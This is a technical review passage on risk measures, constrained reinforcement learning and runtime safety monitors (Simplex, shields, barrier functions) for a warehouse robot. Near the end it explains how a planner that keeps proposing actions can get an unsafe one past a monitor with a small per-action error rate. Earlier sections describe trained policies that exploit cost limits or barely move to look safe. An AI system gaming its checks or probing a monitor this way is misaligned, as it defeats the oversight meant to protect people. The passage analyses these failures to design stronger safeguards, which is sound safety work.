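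Rockafellar and Royset define the *buffered failure probability* as the share of outcomes, starting from the worst, that must be included for the average of $g$ to fall to zero. This share contains all the failures plus enough near-failures to balance them, so it is never lower than the ordinary failure probability. Requiring it to be at most $\delta$ is the same as requiring $\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(g) \le 0$. The two designs have buffered failure probabilities of $9.65 \times 10^{-4}$ and $1.13 \times 10^{-3}$. These values put the designs in the right order but differ by only 17%, which seems little given how differently the designs fail.

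For the vehicle, $g$ could be the distance it needs to stop minus the distance available when a person appears. If the vehicle decelerates at 1 m/s², a shortfall of half a metre means an impact at 1 m/s. This choice avoids the problem with rare collisions because $g$ has a meaningful value on every mission, even when nobody gets hurt.

Estimating the tail is still difficult. Rockafellar and Royset warn that the constraint has no effect on the optimisation if no simulated outcome is a failure for the designs under consideration. At the owner's limit, ordinary simulation will rarely produce failures. The buffered constraint also has an advantage in structural design that mostly disappears for neural networks. If $g$ is a convex function of the design, the constraint is convex too, so with a convex objective any local optimum is the best design. The stopping shortfall, however, is generally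 not a convex function of a network's parameters.

### Axioms for robots

Majumdar and Pavone try to settle which measure a robot should use by asking what properties any sensible measure would have. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires an owner to deposit enough money to cover the costs a robot may cause. The deposit is the measured risk, and it should satisfy six axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement | Measures that violate it |
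|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A controller that costs at least as much as another in every circumstance is at least as risky | Mean plus variance |
| Translation invariance | A fixed extra cost raises the risk by the same amount | None of the five |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the risk | Mean plus variance, exponential utility |
| Subadditivity | Two robots together are at most as risky as the sum of their separate risks | Mean plus variance, exponential utility, VaR |
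| Comonotone additivity | If two costs always rise and fall together, their risks add up | Mean plus variance, exponential utility |
| Law invariance | Only the distribution of costs matters | None of the five |

Majumdar and Pavone also list mean plus variance as violating translation invariance. That appears to be a mistake, because adding a fixed cost raises the mean by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged.

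Measures that satisfy the first four axioms are called *coherent*, a term from finance. CVaR satisfies all six. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR for market risk. Majumdar and Pavone hope robotics will similarly converge on a standard.

Subadditivity matters for common-cause failures. Suppose two warehouse vehicles each cause a cost of 1 on 4% of mornings. If their failures are independent, the CVaR at 5% of their combined cost is 1.03. If they run copies of the same policy and always fail on the same mornings, it is 1.6, twice the 0.8 of a single vehicle. The expected cost is 0.08 in both cases. VaR at 5% ranks the two cases in the wrong order, at 1 for the independent vehicles and 0 for the copies. CVaR is therefore higher for the pair that fails together, while the mean is the same, but this holds only when failures are this common. At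 $5 \times 10^{-8}$ per mission, CVaR is again a multiple of the mean, so it is equal for both pairs.

The case for the axioms is weaker for injuries than for money. Majumdar and Pavone justify positive homogeneity by saying that multiplying all costs by ten only changes the currency unit. But injuring ten times as many people in one accident is not a change of unit, and HSE wants such accidents to be weighted more than in proportion to the number of victims. Majumdar and Pavone also doubt whether subadditivity makes sense for low-level control, where a robot cannot perform the parts of a movement separately.

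### Risk from one step to the next

A limit on CVaR can hold in every situation a mission may lead to and still fail for the mission as a whole. Suppose the vehicle is sent to one of two aisles with equal probability. In the first aisle, the cost is 10 on a tenth of missions and otherwise 0. In the second, it is always 5. The CVaR at 20% is 5 in either aisle, but 6.25 over all missions, because the worst fifth consists of all the missions that cost 10 and some that cost 5. If the owner's limit is 5, the plan exceeds it before the vehicle sets off but meets it as soon as the vehicle enters either aisle.

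*Time consistency* rules this out. It requires that if one plan looks no riskier than another in every situation that could arise at the next step, it must not look riskier now. Majumdar and Pavone show that a designer can achieve this by nesting measures, each of which looks only one step ahead:

$$\rho = Z_0 + \rho_0\big(Z_1 + \rho_1(Z_2 + \dots)\big).$$

Under mild conditions, every time-consistent measure has this form, a result that *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) also builds on.

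Nesting CVaR makes it much more conservative. Suppose a collision requires three unlikely events in succession, each with a probability of 1%: a person steps out, the detector misses them, and a brake slips. The collision probability is $10^{-6}$, and an ordinary CVaR at 5% multiplies it by 20, to $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Nested CVaR multiplies the probability of each event by 20, which gives $0.2^3 = 0.008$. Chow and colleagues call nested measures very conservative because they allow the worst to happen at every step. Majumdar and Pavone still recommend nesting for sequential decisions, though they acknowledge that the result is harder to interpret. For the owner's requirement, a measure of the whole mission seems better because the limit applies to whole missions.

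### A popular method that gives the wrong answer

Reinforcement learning usually finds good policies by working backwards, computing an action's value from its immediate reward and the values of the states it can lead to. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that this principle fails for the CVaR of a whole mission. Chow and colleagues tried to restore it by adding the current risk level $\alpha$ to the state and updating $\alpha$ at every step. Many later methods used this idea, including one for planning the motion of automated vehicles.

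*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that the method can be wrong however finely it divides the risk levels. The paper's counterexample uses rewards, so CVaR at 50% is the average of the worst half of outcomes, and higher is better. A mission starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the controller can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble with a 60% chance of winning 100 and a 40% chance of losing 50. The worst half of missions averages 0 if the controller takes the certain 0 and −14 if it gambles. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the method returns 4.

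The error comes from the order in which the controller and the imaginary adversary choose. Under the correct definition, the controller commits to a policy $\pi$ and the adversary then picks the most damaging weights $\zeta$ for the two starting states. The method reverses the order, so the controller picks the best action for weights it already knows. This can only help the controller:

$$\max_\pi \min_\zeta \theta_\pi(\zeta) \;\le\; \min_\zeta \max_\pi \theta_\pi(\zeta),$$

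where $\theta_\pi(\zeta)$ is the score of policy $\pi$ under weights $\zeta$. In the counterexample, the adversary's best choice is a weight of 60% on state 1, where both actions score 4. An algorithm that breaks this tie in favor of the gamble would report a CVaR of 4 for a policy whose real CVaR is −14.

An error in this direction is dangerous because it makes a policy look safer than it is. Hau and colleagues prove that the same decomposition is correct for evaluating a fixed policy, so an engineer can use it to check a policy after training.

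An older method avoids the problem. The designer fixes the threshold $w$ in the formula for CVaR and adds to the state how much of $w$ the mission has left. Minimising the expected cost above $w$ is then an ordinary problem that a computer can solve by working backwards from the last step, and the designer repeats this for different values of $w$. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses this approach and finds that randomising the actions cannot improve the result, so a safety engineer who objects to randomised policies can use a deterministic one without losing performance. A drawback is that costs below the threshold don't count, so a vehicle with some of $w$ left isn't penalised for a minor scrape unless the designer adds a separate penalty.

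The method is also hard to use for learning, because the usual version gives the algorithm little feedback before the end of a mission. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the problem so that every step produces a reward and repeated updates converge. It also bounds the error from dividing the remaining budget into a finite number of levels. These results make CVaR much more practical for costs such as close approaches, but they don't change the limit for rare collisions.

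### If harm has the right price

An economist could object that a designer who weights harms correctly needs no extra risk-aversion. If a broken leg is a thousand times as bad as a scraped rack, the cost function should reflect that, and the policy should minimise the mean. If ten deaths in one accident are worse than ten separate deaths, the designer can give that accident more weight too. Exponential utility does this, since ranking policies by $\mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma Z}]$ is the same as minimising the mean of a cost function that grows exponentially with $Z$.

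The objection is stronger when there are many missions. Over a million independent missions, policies A and B each accumulate a total cost of about 100,000, with a standard deviation of 300 for A and about 1,000 for B. If the prices are right, an owner who accepts a 5% higher mean to avoid policy B's occasional toppled pallets will almost certainly end up with more damage.

CVaR is harder to defend against this objection than exponential utility, because no fixed assignment of losses to outcomes reproduces it. Suppose a policy topples pallets on 5% of missions, with a loss of 10, and scrapes racks on another 10%, with a smaller loss. Its CVaR at 5% is 10, and it would still be 10 if all the scraping stopped. Whether a scrape affects CVaR depends on how badly other missions went, which is an odd way to value damage.

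One reply is that the designer doesn't know the probabilities. Majumdar and Pavone note that people avoid gambles with unknown odds more than expected-utility theory predicts, but this doesn't show that a vehicle should do the same. The dual form of CVaR gives a better reason because it guards against a model that is wrong by a known factor. A defender of expected cost can answer by averaging over possible models. If there is a 10% chance that the simulator understates collisions by a factor of 20 and a 90% chance that it is right, the expected collision rate is 2.9 times the simulated one. The designer then needs a margin of 2.9 instead of 20, but has to justify the 10%. Because there is so little evidence about rare situations, the larger margin seems wiser.

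Risk-aversion is also not needed to account for an irreversible loss like the destruction of the delivery robot that drove through a crowd. Plain expected reward already favors the safe route if the designer counts reward over the robot's whole working life instead of one trip at a time.

The last reply is that some harm has no acceptable price. Majumdar and Pavone's first assumption is that all costs are in money, and few owners would want to state what they would pay to avoid injuring a worker. Setting a limit on collisions seems to avoid stating a price, but it implies one anyway. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the multiplier that a training algorithm attaches to a constraint as the "price" of violating it. Suppose that loosening the limit from $5 \times 10^{-8}$ to $6 \times 10^{-8}$ would earn the vehicle 0.001 more reward per mission. The implied price of a collision is then $0.001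 / 10^{-8} = 100{,}000$ points, or 10,000 delivered pallets. In a warehouse with wider aisles, the same limit might imply a price of a few hundred pallets.

Still, the owner can set the limit without agreeing to a numerical value for each harm, and a regulator can check it. CVaR requires those values because it averages harms as different as a bruise and a death over the worst missions.

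## How safe are policies trained under constraints?

A limit on collisions protects people only if training produces a policy that stays within it. In comparisons from 2025 and 2026, the better algorithms usually keep the average cost under the limit. But on harder tasks, even the safest policies break a constraint in roughly a tenth of their runs, and policies that also do the task well do so in about a third. The warehouse owner tolerates one dangerous failure per 20 million missions. Benchmark violations are much milder than accidents, which explains only part of the gap.

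### Raising the price of cost

The Lagrangian method replaces the limit $d$ with a price $\lambda$ for each unit of cost. It looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big),$$

which is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of $r_t - \lambda c_t$ at every step. Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the algorithm learns it along with the policy. It runs some missions, measures their average cost $\hat{C}$, improves the policy at the current price, and then updates the price:

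$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\hat{C} - d)\big\},$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. Suppose the cost counts the steps that the vehicle spends within half a metre of a person, the limit is 25, and the policy averages 40. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the first update raises the price from 0 to 0.015. Each tenth of a second of delay costs the vehicle 0.01 points, so it now pays to wait one step to avoid one step too close to somebody. The price keeps rising until the average falls below 25.

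This procedure finds the best policy within the limit if two conditions hold. The algorithm must find the best policy for each penalty weight, and the problem must have strong duality, meaning that the right penalty weight leads to the same optimum as the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues note that strong duality requires conditions such as linearity. A neural network trained on a finite number of missions may not meet either condition, and even if both hold, the guarantee covers only the end of training.

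In practice, the Lagrange multiplier tends to oscillate. It rises while unsafe behavior exceeds the limit, so by the time the policy has adapted, the multiplier is too high and the policy is too cautious. The multiplier then falls, and unsafe behavior increases again. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a broadly recognized problem and finds it worse when a network learns a separate multiplier for each state. A common remedy is to adjust the multiplier with a PID controller, a tool from engineering that also responds to the size and trend of the current excess. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further and estimates the disturbances that push unsafe behavior away from the limit, but its tests are all in simulation.

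### Small steps under the limit

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which dates from 2017, tries to keep every intermediate policy within the limit. From the current policy $\pi_k$, it moves to the solution of

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d, \quad D(\pi_k, \pi) \le \eta,$$

where $D$ measures how differently the two policies choose actions and $\eta$ is a small number. The steps have to be small because the algorithm estimates the cost of each new policy from missions driven by the old one, and these estimates are only accurate for similar policies. If no policy within reach meets the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that lowers the cost as much as possible and ignores the reward.

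If its estimates were exact, CPO would stay within the limit once it got there, but real implementations approximate them from a limited number of missions. Wachi and colleagues list no theoretical guarantee of safety for CPO or for a standard Lagrangian algorithm.

Recovery steps can also prevent CPO from ever reaching the best safe policy, as a small example in *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) shows. The warehouse equivalent is a vehicle that sometimes takes a short cut through a busy aisle and sometimes drives too fast there. The best policy takes the short cut slowly, but recovery steps make the vehicle avoid the aisle instead. The paper's algorithm, also called SB-TRPO, requires only part of the largest possible cost reduction at each step (75% in the experiments) and leaves the rest of the step for improving the reward.

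### Keeping the average under 25

OpenAI released Safety Gym, the first widely used benchmark for these algorithms, in 2019. In it, simulated robots drive to goals or push blocks while avoiding hazards. Its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, followed in 2023. The usual limit is an average cost of 25 per run. *SGPC* (2026) still uses 25 as the default, with 15 and 5 as tighter tests.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent comparison on *CRAX*, a faster benchmark modelled on Safety-Gymnasium. They trained each method for 500 million steps on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten random seeds, and called a policy safe if its average cost over 128 runs was below 25.

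| Method | How it handles cost | Tasks within the limit | Best safe reward (of 24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Learned price | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Small steps, similar to CPO | 83% | 6 |
| PPO-PID | Learned price with a PID controller | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows after violations | 71% | 8 |
| CRPO | Alternates between reward and cost | 58% | 3 |
| PPO-Cost | Subtracts cost from reward | 50% | 1 |
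| PPO-Sauté | Shows the policy its remaining budget | 25% | 1 |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 12% | 2 |

PPO-Lagrangian is clearly the most reliable at keeping the average under the limit, but it rarely earns the most reward. The percentages slightly overstate how well all the methods stay within the limit, because even PPO did so on two of the easiest tasks.

Results vary a lot between random seeds. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval typically extends 40% either side of the mean with three seeds and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three happened to give similar results. Comparisons of methods on three seeds therefore deserve little trust.

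### Runs without a single violation

An average below 25 leaves room for many violations. Wagner and colleagues set the limit to 0 and counted how many runs on Safety-Gymnasium had no violation at all. They compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods, using five seeds and 20 million steps each. These are some of the results for a task in which a robot drives to goals among hazards, with standard deviations:

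| Method | Runs without a violation | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 88% ± 6 | 8.7 ± 5.9 | −2.5 ± 1.3 |
| CPO | 86% ± 5 | 9.3 ± 8.0 | −1.5 ± 0.5 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% ± 7 | 18 ± 6 | 2.4 ± 0.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% ± 13 | 42 ± 18 | 2.8 ± 2.2 |
| FOCOPS | 34% ± 5 | 88 ± 37 | 6.5 ± 3.3 |

The two safest methods have negative rewards, so they largely failed at the task. SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 would count as safe under a limit of 25, although about a third of its runs contain a violation. These figures come from the last 50 runs of training, when the policies still varied their actions at random, and the finished policies might do somewhat better.

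Some tasks are much easier. When a simulated one-legged robot only had to respect a speed limit, CPO, SB-TRPO and three other methods kept to it in practically all runs. PPO-Lagrangian's rate was 58% ± 44. This spread means that some seeds produced policies that almost always kept the limit and others produced policies that almost never did, so anyone deploying one needs to know which kind it is.

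Results from driving simulations are similar. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained PPO-Lagrangian in dense traffic with a cost limit of 25, using ten seeds. The cost exceeded the limit in 39.2% of 500 test runs and was more than four times the limit in 31.6%. The test scenarios came from the same pool as the training scenarios, so unfamiliar roads can't explain the failures.

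Fewer experiments report collisions directly. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven methods in simulation. The paper's own method, VIA, which limits conditional value at risk, collided in 1.7% of runs. A Lagrangian method collided in 36%, compared with 15% for an algorithm with no constraint. The paper also reports a "safety rate", the share of states in which the policy's possible actions stay within safety margins despite sensor noise. The Lagrangian method's safety rate was 94.3%, so a high safety rate is a poor guide to how often a policy collides.

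### On physical robots

A policy that stays within its safety limit in simulation can exceed it on hardware. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports this for a small race car and a four-legged robot. The policies were trained with domain randomization, a common technique that uses many versions of the simulator with different physics. The limit applied to the average over these versions, and a real robot can do worse than the average.

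*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) reports that a safety-trained policy violated constraints 10.04 times per second on a real humanoid robot. Adding a controller that corrects the policy's commands reduced the rate to 0.80 per second.

Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation that worked without further training on a humanoid robot and on a small drone, which flew between waypoints without collisions. The method proposed in *SPiDR* also stayed within its constraints on both robots it was tested on. These demonstrations show that the methods can work outside a simulator, but they are far too short to reveal rare failures.

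### Against the safety integrity levels

We can compare such results with IEC 61508 by treating each run as a three-minute mission, at 20 missions an hour, and counting every violation as a dangerous failure. The last row uses *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), in which a robot policy never violated its hard constraints in 5,000 runs on simple terrain. This shows only that the violation rate per run is below 0.06%, with 95% confidence.

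| Result | Share of runs | Per hour | Orders of magnitude above the upper end of SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian in dense traffic, cost above 25 | 39.2% | 7.8 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 8.9 |
| SB-TRPO among hazards, any violation | 32% | 6.4 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| C-TRPO among hazards, any violation | 12% | 2.4 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| VIA, collision | 1.7% | 0.34 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
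| Lunar robot, any hard violation | below 0.06% | below 0.012 | below 3.1 | below 4.1 | below 6.1 |

The owner's limit is the upper end of SIL 2, so the policies with measured violations exceed it by five to seven orders of magnitude.

This comparison is too harsh in one respect, because cost units do not count accidents. In *CRAX*, a unit can stand for one time step above a speed limit, a foot on the floor that should be in the air, or part of a hazard zone's radius. If each time step above the speed limit costs 1, a cost limit of 25 lets a simulated humanoid speed for about 0.4 seconds per run. According to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Safety-Gymnasium is designed around budgets for expected cumulative cost, and these budgets are not tied to a tolerated injury rate.

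Benchmark designers also place hazards close together to make the task difficult, whereas a warehouse vehicle may drive for hours without anyone stepping in front of it. But even if each run counts as one encounter, VIA's 1.7% is 1,700 times the limit of $10^{-5}$ per encounter derived earlier. These benchmarks are useful for ranking algorithms, as researchers intended, but a low cost on them is no evidence that a policy meets any SIL.

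### No failures to learn from

If dangerous failures occur at the owner's limit, a million training missions will contain 0.05 of them on average and have a 95% chance of containing none. A *CRAX* training run of 500 million steps would cover only 278,000 warehouse missions, with 0.014 expected failures.

A Lagrangian algorithm with a cost of 1 per failure therefore gets almost no signal. Suppose it updates the Lagrange multiplier after every 1,000 missions. If none of them fails, the measured cost is 0 and the multiplier falls by only $5 \times 10^{-8}\,\alpha$. If one fails, the measured cost is 20,000 times the limit. A policy that fails 200 times as often as the owner allows would still show no failures in 99% of these updates. The updates move the multiplier in the right direction on average, but the policy changes long before that average can be measured. When a failure does occur,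 the algorithm also has to work out which of 1,800 decisions caused it.

Faster simulators help only to a limited extent. *CRAX* reaches about a million steps per second on two of its simpler tasks. At that speed, 200 million missions would take four days and contain ten failures if the policy were exactly at the limit. But that would assess only one fixed policy, and training goes through thousands. A realistic simulation of a warehouse full of people would also run much more slowly.

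### Giving the algorithm more to learn from

*Near-miss costs* are the simplest remedy. He et al. assign a cost of 1 to every step in which the robot is within a danger threshold of an obstacle, and end the run if it comes within a smaller collision distance. If one close approach in 10,000 ends in a collision, the owner's limit corresponds to $5 \times 10^{-4}$ close approaches per mission, or 500 in a million missions. This assumes that the ratio stays the same as the policy changes, but training tends to change it because the algorithm is rewarded only for avoiding close approaches. With a threshold of 50 centimetres, a policy can learn to pass people at full speed from 51 centimetres away.

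Harder scenarios make failures more frequent. If a person steps out a thousand times as often in training as in use, and all failures happen on those occasions, a million training missions contain 50 failures instead of 0.05. The designer can then weight each mission by how often it occurs in use, but must know the real frequencies and have thought of the scenario. The order of training also matters. Tomilin and colleagues found that starting with easy levels helped on some of their hardest tasks and made no difference on another. On a robot-arm task, all but one of the methods exceeded the limit when they started from a policy trained without any constraint.

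*Learned failure predictors* estimate how much cost is still to come from the current state. Most constrained algorithms already include one, called a cost critic, which learns to assign a high expected cost to the states before a collision, but only if it has collisions to learn from. Tetteh and Fleming tried to get around this with CLIP, an existing model that scores how well an image matches a text such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". In a racing simulation, none of the scores rose in the 40 steps before a collision. Adding a related score to the reward reduced the share of runs with more than four times the permitted cost from 31.6% to 19.4% in the densest traffic, but raised it from 14.0% to 32.7% in light traffic. These results give little reason to rely on a general-purpose model to recognise danger that the predictor has never seen.

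*Pessimistic models* add a cost wherever the simulator may be wrong. As and colleagues run several versions of the simulator side by side and use

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \kappa\, v(s,a),$$

where $v$ is the variance of their predictions of the next state and $\kappa$ sets the degree of pessimism. They prove that a policy within the limit for $\tilde{c}$ also keeps the limit on the real robot, provided that the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulator's error. That works for uncertain friction or mass, which the designer can vary. If no version contains a kneeling worker, they all agree that the aisle is empty, and the penalty is zero exactly where it should be large.

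### Safety while the policy is learning

The owner's limit applies to the vehicle in use. If all training takes place in a simulator, a collision during training hurts nobody, and Wagner and colleagues explicitly do not aim to prevent such violations. Comparisons of finished policies therefore miss large differences in behavior during training. On a *CRAX* task in which a humanoid must keep to a speed limit, P3O exceeded the cost limit during training by more than 100% on average, but its final policy met it.

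Violations during training matter when the vehicle learns in the real warehouse, because each exploratory action could injure someone. A million missions would also take one vehicle nearly six years of continuous driving. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) requires the expected cost to stay within the limit in every learning mission. Its algorithm draws many possible models of how the system behaves and accepts a policy only if it meets a slightly stricter limit in all of them. With enough samples, at least one model is probably close to reality, so the policy is probably safe there too.

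The proof assumes that the random disturbances are normally distributed, that the designer knows how inaccurate the initial model can be, and that at least one policy is already known to be safe. The margin grows with the square of the number of steps. For the owner's limit and 1,800 steps, one of the sampled models would have to predict the vehicle's next state to within about $10^{-14}$ of the size of the random disturbances, which no model of a warehouse will ever do.

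Vignola and colleagues also tested a practical version on a remote-controlled race car, starting from recorded driving data. In three training runs, it improved the car's driving while keeping the average cost within the limit. The proof doesn't cover the neural networks this version uses. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so a limit above zero allows some collisions. Mestres and colleagues' method also keeps the constraint throughout learning with high probability, but they used less exact estimates to train their humanoid and drone.

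### When the cost function is wrong

All these results take the cost function as given. A hazard that the designer left out adds no cost, so the algorithm will allow any amount of it in exchange for a little more reward. In the block-pushing task in *CRAX*, for example, only the robot incurs a cost for touching a hazard, and the block passes through hazards freely. This is a reasonable simplification for a benchmark, but it would be a mistake in a warehouse, where a pallet can hit something even if the robot moving it doesn't.

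A policy can also lower its cost by travelling less, even when the cost function includes every hazard. Tetteh and Fleming found that lower cost in their racing simulation mostly reflected less distance travelled, and none of the policies they tested completed the route. In dense traffic, 28.6% of the runs with the CLIP score had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% of the runs without it, so part of the apparent gain in safety may come from cars that barely drove.

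The algorithm can also exploit the limit itself by incurring as much cost as it allows. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit from 0 to 15, the other methods became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning substantially more reward. Reporting progress next to cost reveals a vehicle that hardly moves, but not a hazard the designer forgot to include in the cost function. The designer can only find that hazard by checking the vehicle's behavior against something else, such as the hazard analysis or recordings of the vehicle driving near people.

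## Can a simple backup controller carry the requirement?

No training method comes close to one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers therefore often add a check on each of the policy's commands before it reaches the motors, and a much simpler controller that takes over when a command would lead into danger. The requirement then applies mainly to the check and the simple controller, which engineers can analyze with established methods. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) relies on such an arrangement to keep machines safe in operation, partly because formal proofs about large neural networks do not scale.

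### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha pioneered. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical machines. It combines the policy with a *backup controller* and a *monitor*. For the warehouse vehicle, the backup could simply brake in a straight line at 1 m/s². Ten times a second, the system goes through four steps:

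1. The sensors measure the vehicle's speed and its distance to the nearest obstacle.
2. The policy proposes a command for speed and steering.
3. The monitor predicts where this command would take the vehicle by the next decision.
4. If the backup could still stop safely from there, the policy's command goes to the motors. Otherwise the backup takes over.

The states from which the backup can still recover form the *recovery set*. With a stationary obstacle $d$ metres ahead and a speed of $v$ m/s, braking takes $v^2/2$ metres, so the set is

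$$R = \{(d, v) : d \ge v^2/2\}.$$

The switch has to happen while the vehicle is inside this set. Suppose the vehicle approaches a crate at a steady 2 m/s and needs 2 metres to stop from that speed. At 2.3 metres from the crate, the monitor predicts a distance of 2.1 metres at the next decision and lets the command through. At 2.1 metres, it predicts 1.9 metres, so the backup takes over and stops the vehicle 10 centimetres short of the crate. If the monitor switched only after the vehicle had left the set, the backup would start braking at 1.9 metres and the vehicle would hit the crate at about 0.45 m/s.

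For more complicated machines, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, start from the backup's *region of attraction*, the states from which it provably returns the machine to stable operation. A robot can return to its path and still hit something on the way. They therefore remove the unsafe states and require that the backup, once it starts inside the remaining set, never leaves it. Their switching rule is

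$$u = \begin{cases} \text{the policy's command} & \text{if } x' \in R \text{ and } t \ge t_b + T_d, \\ \text{the backup's command} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $x'$ is the predicted next state, $t_b$ the time at which the backup last took over and $T_d$ the minimum time that it stays in control.

The backup also has to work when the policy's computer fails. Nesti and colleagues point out that the delay before a neural network delivers its output often varies widely, because developers optimise the hardware for average speed. Their system runs the policy and the backup in two isolated domains on one chip and can switch to the backup when the policy's command arrives too late.

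### Shields and control barrier functions

A *shield* enforces a formal rule, such as "never enter a crossing while a person is within three metres of it". Before the vehicle drives, a program uses a simplified model of the warehouse to find which actions in each situation leave the vehicle able to keep the rule. The shield blocks all other actions while the vehicle drives. For example, it would block full speed just before an occupied crossing, because the vehicle could no longer stop in time.

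*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) distinguishes filters that replace an unsafe action, as Simplex does, from filters that project it onto a safe one. The second kind often uses a *control barrier function* $h(x)$, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary of the safe set. A command $u$ is permitted if

$$\dot h(x, u) \ge -\kappa\, h(x),$$

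where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under $u$ and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The safety margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. After a time $t$, it is at least $h(0)\,e^{-\kappa t}$, so it never becomes negative. Among the permitted commands, the filter selects the one closest to the policy's own.

For the vehicle approaching a crate, we can use the spare distance $h = d - v^2/2$. If $u$ is the vehicle's acceleration, then $\dot h = -v(1 + u)$, and the inequality becomes $u \le \kappa h / v - 1$. With $\kappa = 1$ per second and a speed of 2 m/s, this gives:

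| Distance to the crate | Spare distance $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 3 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| 4 m | 2 m | 0 |
| 3 m | 1 m | −0.5 m/s² |
| 2 m | 0 | −1 m/s² (full braking) |

At 3 metres, the filter changes a command to hold speed into braking at 0.5 m/s², but leaves a command to brake at 0.8 m/s² unchanged. Simplex would do nothing until 2.1 metres and then brake fully, which is harder on the load but leaves the policy in control for longer.

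Finding a suitable $h$ is the difficult part. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) calls this an open problem for nonlinear machines whose motors have limited power. It also warns that several constraints can conflict and leave no permitted command.

### One rescue in 10,000

Suppose the policy needs rescue once in 100 hours, meaning that it would otherwise cause a dangerous failure. If the monitor and backup together fail in a fraction $p$ of these rescues, the owner's limit requires

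$$10^{-2} \times p \le 10^{-6}, \quad \text{so} \quad p \le 10^{-4}.$$

The backup system may fail in at most one rescue in 10,000, which is a realistic target for a simple braking system. Showing that each part meets its share of the overall requirement takes much less testing than showing that the whole system has at most $10^{-6}$ failures per hour.

The limit on dangerous failures must include a share for needless interventions. If the monitor brakes hard for no reason once an hour, and one such stop in 100,000 throws a pallet onto somebody, these stops alone cause $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour.

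The probability $p$ is also conditional on the situations that this particular policy creates. Suppose most rescues are ordinary ones, such as late braking for a clearly visible person, and the backup fails in one of 100,000 of these. A few are hard because the person stands where both the policy and the monitor detect people poorly, and there the backup fails in one of ten. The developers then train a better policy that needs only a tenth as many ordinary rescues:

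| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rescues per hour | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
| Hard rescues per hour | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Failures per rescue, $p$ | $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5.1 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Dangerous failures per hour | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5.1 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The policy is much better, but the system is only slightly safer. An engineer who multiplied the new rescue rate by the old $p$ would expect $6 \times 10^{-8}$ dangerous failures per hour, which is less than an eighth of the true rate.

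A guarantee that holds for any policy would avoid this problem. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a guarantee requires the monitor to determine the whole set of permitted actions before each decision, with a low probability that the set contains even one unsafe action. A low error rate for each proposed action is not enough, because a planner can keep proposing actions until the monitor accepts an unsafe one. If the monitor wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe actions, and its errors are independent, a planner that makes ten unsafe proposals gets at least one accepted 40% of the time. With 50 unsafe proposals, this rises to 92%.

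This guarantee is much harder to achieve than a failure rate of one rescue in 10,000. Its basic form sums the monitor's error probabilities over all decisions, because some policy might exploit every error. To meet the owner's limit, each permitted set can therefore have at most a $2.8 \times 10^{-11}$ probability of being wrong, the per-decision figure from earlier. Wan and colleagues offer a way to avoid this sum. If the monitor calculates the permitted set by fixed rules from a range of possible states, the only statistical risk is that the true state lies outside this range, and the engineer can bound that risk once for the whole mission.

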